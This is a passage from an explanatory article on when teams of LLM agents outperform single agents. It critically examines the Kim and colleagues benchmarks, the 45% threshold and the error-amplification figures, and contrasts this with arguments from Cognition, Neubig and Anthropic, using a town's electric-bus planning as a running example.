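| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | 17.0%, independent |

Kim and colleagues usually report changes as a percentage of the single agent's score. They therefore give the orchestrator's gain of 28 percentage points in finance as an 80.8% improvement, and the losses in planning as 39% to 70%.

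### Why finance gained and planning lost

The recorded runs help explain the difference. In one PlanCraft task, an agent has to make a wall out of a stone called diorite:

```
One agent:  looks up the recipe (six diorite in a 2 × 3 pattern)
            places the diorite
            crafts the wall

Team:       worker 1 looks up the recipe     (an instant lookup)
            worker 2 checks the inventory    (every agent can see it)
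            worker 3 crafts the wall         (the only necessary step)
```

If an orchestrator divides a task that has no separate parts, the workers have to use part of the budget to exchange messages about it. Suppose a plan needs 30 steps in a fixed order and the budget allows 40. A single agent finishes with 10 steps to spare. A team that uses 15 steps on messages has only 25 left for the plan and fails, even if every message is accurate.

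In the finance example, the single agent searched for news about a merger and found only superficial results. It then skimmed company filings and spent five more turns following leads one at a time, without covering enough of the topic. In the team, one worker studied regulation and news, another the filings, and a third the effects on the company's operations. None of them needed another's results to start, and the orchestrator merged their findings at the end.

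Most of the gain in finance didn't require much coordination. Even independent agents, whose outputs the system simply joined, beat the single agent by 57%. Part of this may come from the scoring, because experts listed the points a good answer should contain, and three joined answers can cover more of them than one.

The town's question contains both kinds of work. Separate workers can study winter range, the power grid and other towns' experience at the same time, as in the finance example. The fleet calculation resembles PlanCraft, because each step needs the previous step's result. A sensible design would have three workers do the reading, then give all three reports to one agent to do the calculations in order.

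### The 45% rule

A team has less to add when one agent already does well. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression, a formula that predicts success from measured properties such as the model's ability, the number of tools and the single agent's score. In this formula, the effect of adding agents depends on how well one agent does:

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 · *B*

*B* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect of extra agents is positive when *B* is low and reaches zero at *B* = 0.040/0.236, or 0.17, which the researchers convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that, extra agents tend to lower the score.

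In a test of software repair, working in teams helped the weaker of two models and hurt the stronger one. GPT-5 nano solved 1 of 20 problems alone and 5 to 7 in teams, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 14 alone and only 6 to 11 in teams.

The rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%) on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The published scores give this result if a team counts as helpful whenever the best of the four team designs beats the single agent. By that standard, the exception was GPT-5, which solved 13 SWE-bench problems alone and 14 in a peer debate.

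This test is easier to pass below 45% than above it. With only 20 tasks per benchmark, each score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so one of four teams can easily beat the single agent by luck. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5 nano scored 25% alone, and its teams scored 20%, 20%, 25% and 30%. This counts as a success for the rule, although three of the four designs gave no benefit. The results above the threshold are more convincing, because the rule succeeds there only if none of the four teams beats the single agent, which happened in six of seven combinations.

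The exact threshold is also uncertain. The 0.040 in the formula could plausibly be anywhere between −0.074 and 0.155, and a different value would move the point where the effect reaches zero. Runs on the same benchmark also tend to be similar, so the 260 runs provide less evidence than 260 independent runs would. When the researchers allowed for this, the term that produces the threshold was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.105). Single-agent success remained a significant predictor, but this only shows that teams also do well on tasks that are easy for one agent.

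In the journal version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". It works best as a warning against adding agents to a system that already succeeds most of the time. Falling below the threshold is a poor reason to add agents, since a single agent averaged only 34.4% on Terminal-Bench and an orchestrator lowered that to 27.8%. The rule also has exceptions above the threshold, such as peer debate on Workbench.

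The complete formula picked the best of the five designs in 87% of the configurations that were not used to fit it, compared with 20% for a random choice. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks as the fitting data. The formula predicted actual success rates poorly on a benchmark that was left out of the fitting.

The researchers also tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus:

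| Model | One agent | Best team | Hybrid team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% |

The model that did best alone gained the least from a team, as the rule predicts. But the formula predicted that the hybrid team would be the best design for all three models, and it was wrong each time.

Models have since become much stronger. If a single agent now succeeds on more tasks, the rule implies that fewer tasks need a team. But newer models may also be better at working together, which could move the threshold. Teams of Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 made small gains on BrowseComp even though a single agent already scored well above 45%, but those comparisons did not control for total tokens.

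### Were the budgets equal?

Kim and colleagues give budgets that are hard to reconcile. They write that the single agent and the teams had the same maximum total number of steps, and that all systems used the same number of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per attempt on average. But the settings they list allow the single agent 10 steps, while three workers with three steps each in up to five rounds could take 45, and three debaters could take 27.

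The paper also states that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. The single agent and the team with an orchestrator had almost the same success rate, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per token. One possible explanation is that the researchers equalized the tokens used for reasoning but not for messages.

If the teams did use more computation, their planning result is even worse, because they lost despite the larger budget. Their gain in finance would be harder to interpret, since the extra tokens might account for part of it. Tests of peer debate that matched budgets more closely found little or no advantage over taking a vote among several answers from one model.

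A developer can run a fairer test with past questions whose answers are known. Suppose one agent answers 40 of 100 correctly, and a team that uses four times as many tokens answers 55. The team then uses nearly three times as many tokens per correct answer. The developer should next give the single agent as many tokens as the team, either for one longer run or for four attempts and a vote. If it now answers 52 correctly, most of the team's apparent advantage came from using more tokens. The remaining three-question difference would be too small to distinguish from chance in a test of this size.

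Larger teams make a fixed budget harder to share. Kim and colleagues fitted this formula to the total number of turns taken by *n* agents:

turns = 2.72 · (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

The estimate is about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten, so doubling the team from three to six nearly triples the number of turns. The researchers conclude that with more than three or four agents, each has too little left for reasoning. But their own test of larger teams showed more variation. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little when an orchestrator had more than five.

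It may also matter which agent gets the stronger model. On BrowseComp-Plus, the researchers paired a strong and a weak model from the same company and swapped their roles. Giving the strong model to the workers instead of the orchestrator raised the score from 19% to 21% with GPT-5 models, from 37% to 42% with Claude models, and from 18% to 23% with Gemini models. These differences are small for a test of 100 questions, but all three are in the same direction. Anthropic's research system instead used its stronger model as the orchestrator. A developer who wants to save money could test both arrangements.

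### What the 17.2-fold figure measures

The study's often-quoted finding that independent agents "amplify errors" 17.2-fold can't mean that the team gives 17.2 times as many wrong answers. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, and 17.2 times that would be more than 900%. Kim and Liu encourage this misreading when they define error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result.

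The paper uses two different measures:

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Task level | Share of tasks that the team and the single agent get wrong | About 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Trace level | Extra work caused by failures of coordination, estimated from the tokens in recorded runs | About 4 to 17 |

The task-level measure is a simple ratio:

amplification = team's failure rate / single agent's failure rate

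Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks on average, so the ratio is 63.0/53.4, or about 1.18. For the team with an orchestrator, the ratio is almost exactly 1.

The 17.2 figure is the trace-level amplification for independent agents, compared with 7.8 for peer debate, 5.1 for the hybrid design and 4.4 for the orchestrator. The researchers used a single value for each design across all six benchmarks. In the regression, trace-level amplification did not by itself significantly predict success (*p* = 0.658), although high amplification seemed to do more harm on tasks where a single agent did well.

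The figure also applies only to the independent design, a very simple kind of team in which nothing compares the agents' answers or takes a vote. A research pipeline whose synthesis agent reads and compares the reports is more like the orchestrator design.

An orchestrator did reduce one kind of error that matters in research, in which an agent fails to use something it has already established. Kim and colleagues measured the rate of this error at 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents, 24.1% for independent agents and 8.3% with an orchestrator. So although a synthesis can lose findings, a second reading can also recover some that an agent has forgotten. Too many channels caused more misunderstandings and conflicts between agents, which occurred in 1.8% of cases with an orchestrator but in 12.4% in the hybrid team, where workers also sent one another messages.

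### The case for one agent

Developers of coding agents have argued for years that dividing work creates conflicts that can't be seen in any single handoff. Yan (2025) makes this argument in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, written for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. In Yan's example, an orchestrator has to build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. It asks one worker for the background and another for the bird. The first builds scenery that looks like Super Mario, the second makes a bird that moves incorrectly, and the last agent has to combine them.

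Giving both workers the original request would help, but often not enough, because earlier conversations and tool calls may have settled details that the request doesn't mention. Yan therefore recommends sharing the complete record of each agent's work. Even then, agents working at the same time can't see each other's current choices, so the bird and the background may still differ in style. Yan explains that every action contains unstated decisions, which can conflict.

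The same thing could happen in the town even if every fact were correct. The cost worker might assume that buses charge only at night, while the grid worker assumes that they also charge at midday. If neither worker states its assumption, the synthesis agent sees no contradiction, and the town gets a budget based on one charging plan and a grid study based on another. A single agent would be more likely to use one plan throughout, because its earlier choice would still be in its context.

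When a task is too long for one context window, Yan suggests using a separate model to compress the history into its key events and decisions. This keeps the work sequential, but the summary can still lose information.

Fixed roles can also leave an agent without the tools it needs. *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems*, an essay by Neubig from the time of GPT-4o, discusses a software-repair system with five agents, one each for planning, reproducing the fault, locating it, editing the code and verifying the repair. The verifier can't check whether the fault also affects another file, because only the locating agent has the tools for that. Neubig recommends one agent with a few general tools for writing code, running it and browsing the web. But separate agents are necessary in some cases, whatever their effect on accuracy, such as when one has access to confidential information or when agents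 represent different people.

Experiments with coding agents support the concern about shared work. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* reports that the best agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them had to divide a job. The senior researcher, Diyi Yang, attributes this to a lack of social intelligence rather than coding skill.

Anthropic uses a team of agents for its own research product, but it now advises many companies to use fewer agents. Its *Building agents* (October 2026) recommended moving the work of many specialized agents back into the main agent. Anthropic had found that businesses often built one agent for each department. One customer had about a dozen specialized agents behind a single service and struggled to give users a consistent experience. The handoffs between agents also made the service slower.

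The alternative is one agent with skills, which are sets of instructions that it loads only when it needs them. To handle a refund, for example, it would load the rules for refunds but not those for shipping. This gives one agent much of the benefit of specialization without a handoff. In several comparisons with business customers, it often produced better results than either a team or a single agent with every instruction in its prompt, and it often cost less and responded faster. According to Cornelißen's German report on the advice, *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), one unnamed customer measured about twice the speed of its earlier team. Cornelißen also lists the management problem that each department tests its own agent and nobody measures the final result.

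These comparisons come from customers with unusually fragmented systems, so they are weak evidence against teams that divide a task by its content. Anthropic still recommends using separate agents when work can be done in parallel, when a single agent struggles with its tools or has conflicting instructions, or when an overfull context measurably lowers performance.

The advice about tools seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that coordination overhead did more harm on tasks with many tools. But that pattern was not statistically significant once they accounted for similarities within each benchmark. They also gave every design access to the same tools, so they didn't test giving each worker only the few it needs.

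### One writer, several readers

By April 2026, Yan had moderated his position. In *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026), he still advises against several agents writing code in parallel, but reports good results when one agent does all the writing and others contribute research, criticism or advice.

Cognition's clearest example is an agent that reviews code written by Devin. It finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, and about 58% of them are severe. The reviewer works best when it starts without Devin's context, because it has less text to consider and can question instructions that Devin accepted, such as a user's request for an insecure design. Devin then uses its context about what the user wants to decide which objections to act on. Yan doesn't compare this with giving Devin the same number of extra tokens to check its own work, so the figures don't show that a second agent is the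 most efficient way to find bugs.

Another arrangement lets a cheap model call a more capable one for help. It worked poorly when the cheap model was Cognition's SWE-1.5, which often failed to identify when it needed help or what to request. It worked better with two strong models, each of which could delegate the subtasks that the other handled better.

This distinction between reading and writing helps reconcile Cognition's warning with Anthropic's description of its research system, published within a day of each other in June 2025. Research workers mostly read, and one lead agent writes the report, so the workers can't overwrite one another's work. They can still make conflicting assumptions, as the town's cost and grid workers did about charging. The risk increases when a worker is told to make a recommendation or a calculation instead of reporting findings.

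### Ten thousand agents and a proof checker

Some impressive results come from far larger teams than Kim and colleagues tested. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their proof, which a computer has checked, shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

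If all the agents ran the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about 100 years. A team can therefore be worthwhile even if one agent could eventually reach the same answer with fewer tokens. It is less clear how much the agents contributed beyond the search. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

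Yan notes that other large demonstrations, in which agents built a web browser or a program that translates code for a computer to run, also had a simple test of success. Such a test changes what a large team can do. Suppose each agent makes an independent attempt that succeeds only once in 1,000 times. The chance that at least one of *n* agents succeeds is 1 − 0.999^*n*, the same calculation as for errors in a report:

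| Agents | Chance of at least one correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The formula is only a rough guide, because real agents often make the same mistakes and large projects also divide the work. But it shows why the method of checking answers matters. Among 10,000 attempts, about ten would be correct, and a vote would almost certainly reject them. A judge that accepted every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones would pass about 100 wrong answers along with the ten correct ones. A proof checker almost never accepts a false proof, so the system can search thousands of failed attempts for a correct one.

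The town could use this method to plan its bus charging. Hundreds of agents could each propose a timetable, and a program could check whether every bus has enough energy for its route and whether the depot stays within its power limit. Ordinary planning software might do the same job more cheaply. The method would not settle whether the buses lose 5% or 30% of their range in the town's winters, because no program can test that without real-world measurements. Adding agents might only turn up more pages that repeat the brochure. The town would get new evidence by measuring a bus's range on a cold day.
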